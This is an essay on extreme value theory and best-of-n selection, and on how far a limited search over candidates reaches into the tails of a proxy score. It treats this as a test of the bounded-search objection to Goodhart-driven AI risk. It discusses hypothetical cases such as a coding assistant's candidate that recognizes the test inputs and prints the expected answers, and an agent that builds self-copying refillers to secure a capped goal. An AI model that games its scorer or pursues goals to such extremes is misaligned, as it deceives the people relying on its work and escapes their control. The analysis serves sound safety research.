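# Extreme value theory and how far limited search reaches into the tails of a proxy

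## What does the bounded-search objection claim?

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate the worst flood of a century from a few decades of river records, and insurers use it to price rare, very large claims. The same mathematics applies to any process that generates options, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one, because that score is the maximum of a sample. Many AI systems do this at some stage. For instance, a language model may draft twenty answers and return the one that a second model rates highest.

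The score in such a process usually stands in for something harder to measure. Goodhart's law is commonly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and AI safety researchers have long asked how badly things go when a capable system optimizes hard for an imperfect score. One reply, the bounded-search objection, is that real systems cannot optimize hard enough for the worst cases to matter. They consider a limited number of options, so they should end up with something fairly ordinary. Whether this holds depends largely on how far the highest-scoring of those options lies from a typical one, and on how much of its high score comes from error.

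### The worry about extreme solutions

The bounded-search objection is a reply to a worry that Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in *Edge instantiation*, a wiki article he last edited in 2016. He argued that for most goals people might write down, the highest-scoring option lies at an edge of the space of options, where it looks bizarre to the person who set the goal. In his example, taken from the story of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, someone tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, expecting it to use about four buckets of water. If the agent's score rises with the amount of water touching the inside of the cauldron, four thousand buckets score higher than four, so the agent floods the workplace.

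The obvious fixes do not solve the problem. If a rule forbids the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it can still build other agents to carry the rest of the water. If the score is capped, so that four buckets or more earn 1 and anything less earns 0, the agent still has a reason to do more than fill the cauldron. It may estimate that a simple plan has a 99.9 percent chance of success, and it can raise that to 99.99 percent by building copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron in case something removes the water. Yudkowsky takes the general reason from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that a search that maximizes some features of a solution tends to drive the features it ignores to extreme values.

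All of this concerns the maximum, but no physical system finds the maximum over a rich space of plans. In *Attainable optimum*, Yudkowsky defines an agent's attainable optimum as the option it most prefers among those that it can both bring about with its material means and discover with its limited powers of thought. Running the agent produces that option, though the theoretical best may be far better. The safety side therefore accepts from the outset that search is limited. *Edge instantiation* also concedes that an agent with a narrow range of strategies may produce only normal-looking solutions, and switch to extreme ones once it can search more widely.

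Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) study the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, ends in human extinction, but they stay agnostic about whether it is true. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, a series of posts that overlaps with their paper, points out that someone can accept the hypothesis and still doubt that AI is dangerous, because they expect the necessary amount of optimization to be unreachable in practice. The bounded-search objection is an argument for that doubt.

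### A coding assistant that submits its best program

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant for a function that merges two customer lists and removes the duplicates. The assistant independently writes n programs, called *candidates*, an automatic scorer rates each one, and the assistant submits the one with the highest rating. This procedure is *best-of-n selection*. The *base distribution* is the probability distribution from which the candidates come. It describes how often the assistant writes each possible kind of program before any selection.

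Every candidate has a *true value*, V, which is how good it really is by the standard that matters, in this case the programmer's actual needs. The scorer has no access to V. It produces a *proxy score*, U, perhaps from a handful of tests and a trained model's opinion of the code. The *error*, X, is the proxy score minus the true value, so that U = V + X. A positive error means that the scorer has overrated the program. Suppose the assistant writes these three, with numbers invented for illustration:

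| Program | True value V | Error X | Proxy score U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but slow | 7 | −1 | 6 |
| Works on most names, fails on accented ones | 5 | +2 | 7 |
| Recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected answers | 0 | +9 | 9 |

The assistant submits the third program, which has the highest score but is worthless. If it had stopped after two, it would have submitted the second and made only a mild mistake.

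Whether that pattern is common depends on the *tails* of the distributions involved. A tail is the part of a distribution far from its typical values, and the relevant property here is the probability of exceeding a high threshold. The forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* models optimization by splitting the score into true value V plus error X and keeping only candidates whose score exceeds a threshold. It then examines how their average true value changes as the threshold rises. Increasing n has much the same effect as raising the threshold. The model makes two strong assumptions, that V and X are statistically independent and that optimizing resembles this kind of filtering.

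### The premises, and who has argued for them

The objection seems to have no standard statement, so the version below is a reconstruction from arguments that several people have made, often for related but different purposes.

1. Real systems examine few options. The space of possible programs or plans is astronomically large, and any physical system evaluates a vanishing share of it.
2. The best of a few options is close to a typical one. Selection can only choose among the candidates that the base distribution supplies.
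3. Options close to typical are safe. Scorers are most reliable on ordinary candidates, and people know from experience what ordinary candidates do.

If all three hold, real systems do not reach the extreme solutions that Yudkowsky described.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives the best-known support for premise 1. Grace argues that maximizing a utility function is computationally intractable, so every goal-directed thing that physically exists is at most a "pseudo-agent", which pushes toward a goal without taking every opportunity to advance it. In the comments on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner reports considering "at most three plans" in most planning sessions, with most of the work done earlier by the habits and mental models that produce the plans. Another commenter there dismisses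 argmax, the rule of taking the top-scoring option, as mostly worthless for real-world planning.

The commenter cfoster0 comes closest to making the whole argument, in the LessWrong thread *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* An agent could draw possible futures from a generator that has learned from past successes, evaluate some number of them, and choose a good one. The generator would mostly propose futures that resemble what worked before, and evaluations of those tend to be accurate. A better generator also needs fewer draws, so the agent is less likely to pick a future that the evaluator overrates.

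cfoster0 illustrates this with pictures of faces. A face classifier scores how face-like an image is, and ordinary classifiers give absurdly high scores to some images that no person would take for a face. A process that sampled from all possible images, with a strong preference for high scores, would find those images. But suppose someone takes 10,000 images from a model trained to generate faces and keeps the five with the highest scores. cfoster0 bets that all five will still be faces. The selection can only choose among images that the generator makes. This is the strongest case for premise 2, although cfoster0 offered it as a bet and did not run the experiment.

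Grace's essay has a similar example that bears on premise 3. Almost none of the machine-made faces on a well-known website look blatantly wrong, and Grace takes this as a sign that learned models make smaller errors than safety researchers fear. Grace does recall seeing one face made of neon green goo, but guesses that developers could make such failures rare. A rare failure hardly matters to someone who looks at one random picture, but it matters a great deal to someone who generates thousands and keeps the one with the top score, if the scorer rates goo highly.

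Even *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which treats Goodhart's law as a serious danger, allows the objection's conclusion in conditional form. According to the overview of its argument, the risk is contained if optimization is limited. What counts as limited remains an open question.

Turner's own argument doesn't rely only on the number of plans being small. Turner expects a sensible agent to avoid lines of thought that would exploit flaws in its own judgment. In *Seriously, what goes wrong with "reward the agent when it makes you smile"?*, Turner also expects a system trained on smiles to pick up habits, such as telling a joke when a person is near, and probably not a single overriding drive to produce smiles. The bounded-search objection doesn't need these claims about what AI systems will be motivated to do. It assumes that the system takes whatever scores best, and it relies on the numbers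 alone, so it is easier to check.

### Replies from the same threads

Wei Dai, answering Turner, disputed the inference that a planner who considers only a few options will consider safe ones. He argued that people plan roughly as Turner describes, yet still invent or fall into cults and crazy ideologies. Dai thought this happens because dangerous thoughts are dense enough for even a limited search to hit them often, at least across a whole society. An AI as competent as a society might have to search as much as a society does, and would then run the same risk. Turner replied that many such episodes involve other people optimizing ideas to win converts, but granted that a planner can stumble on a bad plan, and asked, "what is the risk, quantitatively?"

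In the other thread, cfoster0's main opponent, DaemonicSigil, estimated that taking the best of 10,000 samples in the face example applies about 14 bits of selection, where each bit halves the field (the exact figure is 13.3). The scheme is safe if the generator needs more selection than that to produce an image that fools the classifier, and DaemonicSigil allowed that the threshold might be high enough for the scheme to be fine in practice. Nobody in the exchange measured the threshold, which depends on the tail of the base distribution and could be 15 bits for one generator and 50 for another.

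DaemonicSigil had two further complaints. The first was that anyone can make a system safe by weakening its search enough, but a system that weak cannot do much. The second was that many planners don't just draw candidates at random and pick from the results. Monte Carlo tree search, which is common in game-playing programs, looks ahead through possible moves and spends most of its effort on branches that have scored well so far. Premise 2 describes independent draws, but a search that learns from earlier scores can move much further from the typical candidate with the same number of evaluations.

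### What "extreme" can mean

In these exchanges, "extreme" can describe a score, an error or an outcome. An *extreme score* is a value of U far out in the tail of the base distribution's scores. An *extreme error* is a very large X, meaning the scorer has badly misjudged the candidate. An *extreme outcome* is a drastic effect in the world of acting on the candidate, for example by running the program.

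Premise 2 is strongest when applied to scores. When the tail is thin, the best of a hundred programs scores only a little higher than the best of ten. But a program with an ordinary score can still have a large error. In the table, the program that prints the expected answers stands out with a score of 9. If the task were easier and legitimate programs also scored 9, its error would still be 9 points, but a reviewer who checked only for suspiciously high scores would miss it.

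A large error need not lead to a drastic outcome. The programmer might run the cheating function on real data, get nothing useful back and delete it. A program with an ordinary score can also cause a drastic outcome. For example, a tidy merge function with one wrong default setting could overwrite the company's only copy of its customer list. The scorer's tests would miss the fault because they run on spare copies. If V counts the full harm of losing the data, the error is enormous too, but it can't be detected from the score. If the assistant writes a program like that one time in fifty, near-typical candidates are already unsafe, so premise 3 is false for this assistant, and searching less would not make them safe.

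The same distinction applies to the cauldron. Under the capped score, the simple plan has an expected score of 0.999 and the plan with the self-copying refillers has 0.9999. These scores are so close that limiting how high a score the search can reach would not separate the plans, though their effects on the building are very different. How often the agent's planning proposes the refillers could separate them. Yudkowsky saw a difficulty with this too, because one of the routines that suggest plans might itself be optimizing hard for something incidental, such as using as little disk space as possible, and might select the strange plan for that reason. The agent could then choose between three plans at the last step, as Turner does, after a much larger search had already decided which three.

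## How far is the best of n candidates from a typical one?

Premise 2 of the bounded-search objection is that the best of a few options is close to a typical one. If the options' scores are independent draws from a known distribution, we can calculate exactly how close. The answer depends on how we measure closeness and on the tail of the distribution.

### The distribution of the maximum

Let F(x) be the probability that an unselected candidate has a proxy score of x or less. The best of n candidates scores x or less only if every one of them does. When the draws are independent, the n probabilities multiply, so this happens with probability F(x)^n. Suppose 90 percent of the coding assistant's programs score 7 or less. A single program then has a 10 percent chance of beating 7, while the best of twenty has an 88 percent chance, because 0.9^20 is about 0.12.

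A quick estimate of the best of n scores is the score that a single candidate exceeds with probability 1/n. On average, one of n candidates exceeds it. Majumdar, Pal and Schehr (2019) define the typical value of the maximum this way in *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables*. The best of n exceeds that score with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, which is 65 percent for n = 10 and approaches about 63 percent as n grows.

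For any continuous distribution, the share of the base distribution that lies above the best of n candidates averages 1/(n + 1). *The Three Extreme Value Distributions* (Hansen, 2020) shows this with a short integral, but it also follows from symmetry. If the assistant writes one more program, each of the n + 1 programs is equally likely to be the best, so the new one beats all the others with probability 1/(n + 1). The actual share varies around this average. With a thousand candidates, it falls between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 330 nine times out of ten.

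The best of a thousand candidates ranks above about 99.9 percent of what the assistant writes, whatever the scorer, so it is never close to typical in rank. Premise 2 can only be true if "close" refers to the score itself or to some other property of the program. The distance in score depends on how quickly the tail falls.

### Light tails and heavy tails

A distribution is *light-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls at least as fast as some exponential e^(−λx) with λ > 0. The normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, and so is the distribution of any score with a maximum. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its tail falls more slowly than every such exponential. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) gives the usual formal definition, which is that a random quantity Y is heavy-tailed if the expected value of e^(λY) is infinite for every positive λ.

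Power laws are the best-known heavy tails. In a power law, the probability of exceeding x is roughly proportional to x^(−α) when x is large, and α is the *tail exponent*. A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 2, doubling a high threshold divides the probability of exceeding it by about four, no matter how high the threshold already is. In a normal distribution, the probability falls by a larger factor with each doubling. Moving from 2 to 4 standard deviations above the mean divides it by about 700, and moving from 3 to 6 divides it by more than a million.

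The tail exponent α also determines which averages are finite. Mikosch and Yslas (2019), in *Gumbel and Fréchet convergence of the maxima of independent random walks*, note that the average of the s-th power is finite when s is below α and infinite when s is above it. A score with a tail exponent of 1.5 therefore has a finite mean but infinite variance. Comparing sources requires knowing which exponent each one quotes. Hansen and Majumdar's group describe power laws by their density, which falls like x^(−α−1), so a density exponent of 3 corresponds to a tail exponent of 2.

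### What a tenfold larger search buys

The typical best of n scores grows roughly like the value x that a single score exceeds with probability 1/n. For the exponential distribution, e^(−x) = 1/n gives x = ln n (the natural logarithm). For a power law, x^(−α) = 1/n gives x = n^(1/α). For a uniform score between 0 and 1, x = 1 − 1/n. The normal distribution has no simple exact solution, but its tail probability is close to e^(−x²/2) divided by x√(2π). Ignoring the divisor, which changes slowly, gives x ≈ √(2 ln n). This is too high for realistic n. At n = 1,000 it gives 3.72, while the average best score is 3.24.

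The table gives that average, which lies a little above the typical value in most cases. The normal column is in standard deviations above the mean. The exponential distribution has mean 1, and the power law starts at 1 and has mean 2.

| Candidates n | Uniform, 0 to 1 | Standard normal | Exponential | Power law, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 1.54 | 2.93 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 3.24 | 7.49 | 56 |
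| 1 million | 0.999999 | 4.86 | 14.4 | 1,770 |
| 1 billion | 0.999999999 | 6.09 | 21.3 | 56,000 |
| Formula | n/(n + 1) | none exact | about ln n + 0.58 | about 1.77√n |

With normal scores, each tenfold increase in the number of draws raises the average best score by less than the one before. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page that compares ways of computing the normal column, gives 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred, a gain of 0.97. Going from a billion draws to ten billion raises the average only from 6.09 to 6.45. With exponential scores, every tenfold increase adds about 2.3 points. With the power law, a tenfold increase multiplies the best score by about 3.2, the square root of ten, however large the search already is. With uniform scores, it closes nine tenths of the remaining gap between the best score and the maximum.

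The columns also differ in how many candidates are needed to double the expected best score of a thousand candidates. That number is 4,000 for the power law, about 1.8 million for the exponential, and a little over ten billion for the normal distribution. The uniform score can't double, since it is already close to its maximum.

So the objection is well supported when scores are normally distributed. If a company raised its sampling budget from a thousand programs to a billion, it would pay a million times as much, and its best score would rise from 3.24 to 6.09 standard deviations. If the scores followed the power law, the same increase would multiply the best score by a thousand, and premise 2 would be false in any useful sense.

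The columns also differ in how predictable the best score is. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the normal maximum a standard deviation of about 0.35 for a thousand draws and 0.25 for a million, so larger searches give more consistent results. For the exponential, the standard deviation stays near 1.28. For the power law with exponent 2, it is infinite, and a few very large best scores pull up the average. Half of all searches over a thousand such candidates have a best score below 38, although the average best score is 56.

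Even among normal distributions, the spread matters as well as the shape. Yano and Ishibashi (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show that incorrect answers with normally distributed rewards can dominate selection despite a lower average reward, if their variance is large enough. Suppose correct programs have a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while incorrect ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Using the table, with a thousand programs of each kind, the best correct one scores 5.24 on average and the best incorrect one 4.86. With a million of each, the best incorrect one leads by 7.29 to 6.86. The ranking of the two groups can therefore change as n increases, even though the best score in each grows slowly.

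### The three limit families

The differences between the columns reflect the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett outlined in 1928 and Boris Gnedenko made rigorous in 1943. It is the counterpart for maxima to the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent draws tend toward a normal distribution if the variance is finite.

Take the best of n, subtract a centring constant and divide by a scaling constant, both of which may depend on n. If the result settles into a limiting distribution as n grows, and that limit is not a single fixed value, then it must belong to one of three families:

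- The *Fréchet* family, exp(−z^(−α)) for positive z, is the limit for power-law tails.
- The *Gumbel* family, exp(−e^(−z)), is the limit for a wide range of tails that fall faster than any power law, including the normal and the exponential.
- The *Weibull* family, exp(−(−z)^β) for negative z, is the limit for scores with a maximum, when the probability of landing within a small distance of that maximum shrinks like a power β of the distance.

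Each formula gives the probability that the rescaled best score is z or less. Two of them take only a line to derive. For the exponential distribution, substituting x = ln n + z into F(x)^n gives (1 − e^(−z)/n)^n, which tends to exp(−e^(−z)). For a pure power law, substituting x = n^(1/α)z gives (1 − z^(−α)/n)^n, which tends to exp(−z^(−α)). For large n, the distribution of the exponential maximum therefore shifts upward by ln n without changing shape, while that of the power-law maximum stretches by a factor of n^(1/α).

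The *domain of attraction* of a family is the set of base distributions whose maxima converge to it. *Random Pareto front surfaces* (2024) gives a single formula for all three families, exp(−(1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ)), where μ sets the location and σ the scale. The shape parameter ξ is positive for Fréchet, where it equals 1/α, and negative for Weibull. The Gumbel formula is the limit as ξ goes to zero.

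The name "Weibull" can mislead because reliability engineers use it for a different distribution, which has no upper limit and lies in the Gumbel domain. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* calls the clash historical, and some authors call the limit family "reversed Weibull" to avoid confusion.

The theorem does not guarantee that a limit exists. The geometric distribution, which counts coin tosses up to the first head, has none because its whole-number steps never become small compared with the spread of the maximum. Scores with many ties at the top also need separate treatment. The theorem assumes independent draws, but Majumdar and colleagues explain that the same families apply when correlations reach only a limited distance along a sequence, since widely separated stretches are then almost independent. As a rough illustration, a thousand programs made up of a hundred groups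 of near-copies behave more like a hundred independent draws than a thousand. There is no general theory for strong correlations.

### The version for thresholds

A second theorem, named after James Pickands, Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan, describes every candidate above a high threshold instead of only the best one, so it fits the filtering that *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* uses as its model of optimization. If the base distribution is in one of the three domains of attraction, then as the threshold rises, the distribution of the candidates' excess over it approaches a *generalized Pareto distribution*. Under that distribution, the probability that the excess is larger than y is (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), or e^(−y/σ) when ξ is zero. The parameter ξ is the same one that describes the maximum, while σ depends on the threshold.

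How far candidates overshoot a filter's threshold, on average, depends on the distribution of their scores. Normal scores above 3 average 3.28, and those above 6 average 6.16, so candidates that pass a stricter filter cluster closer to its threshold. Exponential scores exceed any threshold by 1 on average. For the power law with exponent 2, the average excess equals the threshold, so candidates that score above 100 average 200.

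### The Gumbel family is not the same as light tails

The three families correspond only partly to heavy (Fréchet), light (Gumbel) and bounded (Weibull) tails. Every distribution in the Fréchet domain is heavy-tailed, but many heavy-tailed distributions lie outside it. The Gumbel domain includes some heavy-tailed and some light-tailed distributions, as a population biology paper, *How fast extinction occurs in bisexual populations with size-depending mating dynamics?* (2025), correctly states. *An entropic view of Pickands' theorem* (2008) wrongly describes distributions in the Gumbel domain as "light tailed".

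The log-normal distribution is the standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution whose maximum, suitably centred and scaled, has a Gumbel limit. A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm is normal, which often happens when the quantity is a product of many independent factors. The distribution is heavy-tailed because its tail falls more slowly than any exponential, but the tail still falls faster than any power law. Mikosch and Yslas give the centring and scaling constants for the Gumbel limit.

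The best of n log-normal candidates can score far above a typical one, even though the log-normal is in the Gumbel class. If a typical candidate scores 1, about one candidate in ten scores above 3.6, one in a thousand above 22, one in a million above 116 and one in a billion above 400. Raising n from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies the score that one candidate in n exceeds by 1.9, and raising n from a hundred million to a billion multiplies it by 1.5. This multiple shrinks as n grows, unlike that of a power law, but each tenfold increase in n still adds more points than the last.

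Stretched exponentials, with tails like exp(−x^δ), are heavy-tailed when δ is below 1, yet Majumdar and colleagues find a Gumbel limit for every positive δ. The typical maximum grows like (ln n)^(1/δ), and its spread widens with n when δ is below 1 and narrows when δ is above 1. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives a bound on the expected reward of best-of-n selection for language models. If the rewards have tails no heavier than a stretched exponential with exponent θ, the bound grows at the same rate, (ln n)^(1/θ).

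At ordinary sample sizes, a heavy-tailed distribution in the Gumbel domain can produce higher top scores than a power law. With a tail of exp(−√x), one candidate in a thousand scores above 48, compared with 32 for the power law in the table. The power law produces higher top scores only beyond about 5,500 candidates. Knowing only that a scorer's errors belong to the Gumbel domain is therefore very little help in predicting how large the best of a thousand will be.

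The third match also fails. Majumdar's group point out that a score with a maximum can still have a Gumbel limit if the probability vanishes fast enough near that maximum. The Gumbel domain therefore contains bounded, light-tailed and heavy-tailed scores.

The family also depends on the scale of measurement. If a score has a power-law tail, its logarithm has an exponential-type tail and belongs to the Gumbel domain. Taking logarithms doesn't change which candidate scores highest, so the assistant would submit the same program either way. A tail exponent is therefore informative about safety only when the scale is meaningful, for example when the score and the true value share the same units, as in U = V + X.

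### How slowly the normal maximum reaches its limit

Fisher and Tippett noticed in 1928 that the normal maximum approaches the Gumbel distribution with "extreme slowness". Peter Hall proved in 1979 that, even with the best centring and scaling constants, the largest difference over all scores x between the true probability F(x)^n and the Gumbel approximation shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln n. The constants in most textbooks do slightly worse. For those, Lei, Ma and Tian (2025), in *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes*, derive a difference of about (ln ln n)²/(16e ln n) when n is large.

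Gasull, Jolis and Utzet (2013), in *On the norming constants for normal maxima*, computed the difference for several sets of constants. Even with the best set, the difference is about 0.015 at n = 1,000 and still 0.005 at n = ten billion. Hansen simulated ten million samples of 100 and of 1,000 normal draws, and the histograms of their maxima visibly differed from the Gumbel curve. Similar simulations for a bounded score and a power law showed no visible mismatch.

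An error of 0.015 does little harm to an estimate of the median, but it matters a great deal for a safety question about a one-in-a-thousand outcome, because it is fifteen times larger than the probability being estimated. If F is known, computing F(x)^n directly avoids this error. Fisher and Tippett proposed a "penultimate" approximation that is closer at finite n, and *Tauberian Korevaar* (2022) recommends it for numerical work. *On accompanying measures and asymptotic expansions in limit theorems* (2020) constructs a sequence of approximations for the Gumbel domain that converge much faster than the Gumbel distribution itself.

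Slow convergence also makes some tails in the Gumbel domain look bounded and others look like power laws. Hansen's test for the Gumbel domain is whether the slope of (1 − F)/f, where f is the density, goes to zero at high scores. At any finite score, that slope acts as a local value of ξ. For the normal distribution, it is −0.08 at the score that one candidate in a thousand exceeds. An analyst who treated this as the true ξ would conclude that scores have a ceiling near 6.7, although the normal distribution has none, and would put the chance of scoring above 6 at about two in a trillion. The true chance is about one in a billion. For the log-normal, the local value at the one-in-a-thousand score is +0.21, which resembles a power law with a tail exponent of 4.7.

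### What a sample of n cannot show

These growth rates assume that we know the tail of the distribution, but in practice we only have a sample. A thousand scores give a reasonable estimate of the score that one candidate in ten exceeds and a rough estimate of the score that one in a thousand exceeds. They contain almost no direct information about the score that one in a million exceeds, because the chance that the sample includes even one candidate above it is only about one in a thousand. Tail estimators fill this gap by fitting a curve to the highest scores and assuming that it also holds beyond them.

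*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) explicitly assumes that the upper tail of the reward distribution is normal. Its method predicts the best reward from a large number of samples by extrapolating from a smaller number, which requires a model of the tail beyond the observed range. The reward distributions examined in the paper often have a skewed body, but their tails closely match a truncated normal distribution. The assumption is reasonable if the same process produces the rewards inside and outside the observed range.

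This can fail for the coding assistant. Suppose its programs' scores are normally distributed, except that one program in 10,000 recognizes the test inputs and scores 20 standard deviations above the mean. A developer who samples 1,000 programs has a 90 percent chance of seeing none of these. The scores will then look normal, and the developer will predict from the table that the best of a million programs will score 4.86 standard deviations above the mean. But a million programs will include about a hundred that recognize the test inputs, so the best will score 20.

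More careful curve-fitting would not help, because the sample contains no programs from the second group. The developer can only use these data to put an upper limit on that group's base rate, the share of unselected programs that cheat. If no program in a sample of n has some property, the usual 95 percent upper limit on the property's base rate is about 3/n. For a thousand programs that don't cheat, the limit is 0.3 percent. At that rate, a search over a million programs would include about 3,000 that cheat.

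## Why does the winner's score overstate its value?

The growth rates above describe the winning program's proxy score, U, but the programmer who runs it gets its true value, V. The winner's score tends to be too high even if the scorer doesn't overrate programs in general. A program can come first because it is good or because the scorer happened to overrate it, and most winners come first for both reasons.

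*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this effect in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several investments and recommend the one with the highest estimate. The paper assumes that the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors on each option average zero. A manager who always follows the recommendation will still be disappointed on average.

### The proof

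Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a proof that fits on one line. Let a be the candidate with the highest score and b the candidate with the highest true value. Then

U_a − V_a ≥ U_a − V_b ≥ U_b − V_b.

The first step holds because b is at least as valuable as a, and the second because a scores at least as high as b. The right-hand side is the scorer's error on b. The true values alone determine which candidate is b, so the expected error on b is zero. The expected error on the winner is therefore at least zero, and it is above zero whenever another candidate has some chance of outscoring b.

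The proof doesn't require normal distributions or independent errors. It also gives no indication of how large the overstatement is.

### Equally good candidates

The overstatement is easiest to calculate when all candidates have the same true value. The candidate with the largest error then gets the highest score, so the expected overstatement is the average maximum of n errors. For independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, this is 0.85 for three candidates and, as given earlier, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. All of the winner's apparent advantage is error, so the programmer would do just as well by choosing at random.

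The overstatement shrinks when candidates differ in quality, because the best one then often has the highest score. Smith and Winkler considered three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, and the same unit errors. When Δ is 1, the chooser picks the best option 73 percent of the time and the expected overstatement is 0.54. The overstatement falls to 0.07 when Δ is 3. These figures are from Smith and Winkler (2007), which corrected a faulty simulation that had given an overstatement of 0.22 when Δ is 1.

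Errors that candidates share inflate the winner's score less than independent errors do. Suppose two programs are equally good, and the scorer is equally likely to rate each one a point too high or a point too low. If the errors are independent, the higher score is a point too high three-quarters of the time and a point too low otherwise, so it overstates the winner's value by half a point on average. If the scorer always makes the same error on both programs, rating both too high in some runs and both too low in others, the average overstatement is zero and there is no optimizer's curse.

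### Normal value and normal error

Now suppose true value V also varies, and that V and the error X are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score U = V + X then has a standard deviation of √2, so the best of a hundred candidates scores 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55, on average. Since V and X have the same distribution, each contributes half of this on average, so the winner's expected true value is about 1.77 and the other 1.77 is error.

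For unequal variances, the share of the winner's score that is true value is

λ = var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)).

The covariance of V − λU with U is var(V) − λ(var(V) + var(X)), which is zero for this λ. Jointly normal quantities with zero covariance are independent, so the mean of V − λU remains 0 when U is known. The expected true value of a candidate that scores u is therefore λu. If the mean true value is μ instead of 0, and the errors still average zero, the expected true value is μ + λ(u − μ).

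The table uses this formula to compare a perfect scorer with two imperfect ones. True value has a standard deviation of 1 in all three cases, and each entry is an average for the winner.

| Candidates n | Perfect scorer: true value | Error s.d. 1: score | Error s.d. 1: true value | Error s.d. 3: score | Error s.d. 3: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 4.87 | 0.49 |
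| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 7.93 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 10.25 | 1.03 |
| 1 million | 4.86 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 15.38 | 1.54 |

A poor scorer wastes most of the search. With an error standard deviation of 3, the winner among a million candidates is no better than the one a perfect scorer would pick from ten. But the winner's true value still rises with n in every column, and *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes such a proxy as "inefficient, but it's not doomed". When value and error have equal variances and there are a hundred candidates, the scorer overrates the winner about 99 times in 100, and the winner is better than the average candidate just as often.

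The gap between score and value also grows with n, from 1.09 for ten candidates to 3.44 for a million when the variances are equal. A widening gap is not evidence that further search does harm, because harm begins when true value falls as the score rises, and independent normal errors never cause that.

If value and error are independent and normal, the thin tail of the errors makes a search of any size safe from scoring errors, so the bounded-search objection is not needed in this case. A developer who cuts n from 1,000 to 10 loses more than half of the winner's expected true value and gains no protection.

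In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton derive the same formula and call the loss it describes *regressional Goodhart*, a term from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects. They also show that the formula holds approximately for any error distribution if the errors are small and bounded and true value is normal. They then compared the formula with results from language models' answers, using a large reward model (a trained model that scores outputs) in place of human judgment and smaller ones as proxies. As the proxy score increased, the large model's score rose and then fell. Independent normal error cannot produce a fall, so they concluded that the errors had some other distribution or that another Goodhart effect was involved.

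According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), selection still raises true value without limit when normal value and error are correlated, as long as var(V) is larger than var(X). But among the selected candidates, the correlation between score and value tends to zero as the threshold rises. Normal scores cluster just above a high threshold, so the small differences between them are a poor guide to value. A developer who inspected only the top-scoring programs could find their scores almost useless for ranking them, even though selecting by score had greatly raised their average quality.

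### The winner's curse in auctions

Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described a closely related effect in 1971. Thaler (1988) retells their argument in *The Winner's Curse*. Several companies bid for drilling rights on a tract of land that is worth the same to all of them. Each company's experts estimate the tract's value, and the estimates are correct on average. The company with the most optimistic experts tends to bid the most, so the winner has probably overestimated the tract, and the engineers said that a company should feel ill about winning against 50 rivals.

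They found bids that looked consistent with this. In a 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. Thaler notes that these figures do not prove that anyone bid irrationally. Later analyses of leases in the Gulf of Mexico differed on whether the companies had lost money, partly because they assumed different interest rates and oil prices.

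A classroom experiment gives cleaner evidence because the experimenters knew the true value. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8, to business students in 48 auctions. The students underestimated the value, with an average estimate of $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners overpaid by an average of $2.01.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, treats auctions and best-of-n selection as two ways of taking the highest of several noisy judgments, although an auction has many estimates of one object and best-of-n selection has one estimate for each of many objects. The auction corresponds to the case of equally good candidates, because every bidder is estimating the same value. Arbuzov points out that an accurate bidder is then less likely to win. Among ten bidders who bid their estimates, one with a perfect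 estimate wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions.

### A measured case from genetics

Genome-wide association studies test around a million genetic variants for a link with a trait such as body mass index. Researchers report the variants that pass a strict threshold for statistical significance, then look for the same links in a new group of people. Each estimated effect is the true effect plus sampling error, so the threshold selects partly for errors that make effects look larger.

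Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, compared predicted and actual replications in 100 papers. The uncorrected effect sizes implied that 1,498 of 1,652 genetic locations would replicate, but only 793 did. Correcting for the winner's curse lowered the prediction to 888. In the 39 papers that studied people of similar ancestry in the discovery and replication stages and accurately reported how many people they had tested for each variant, the corrected prediction was 458 replications and the actual number was 457.

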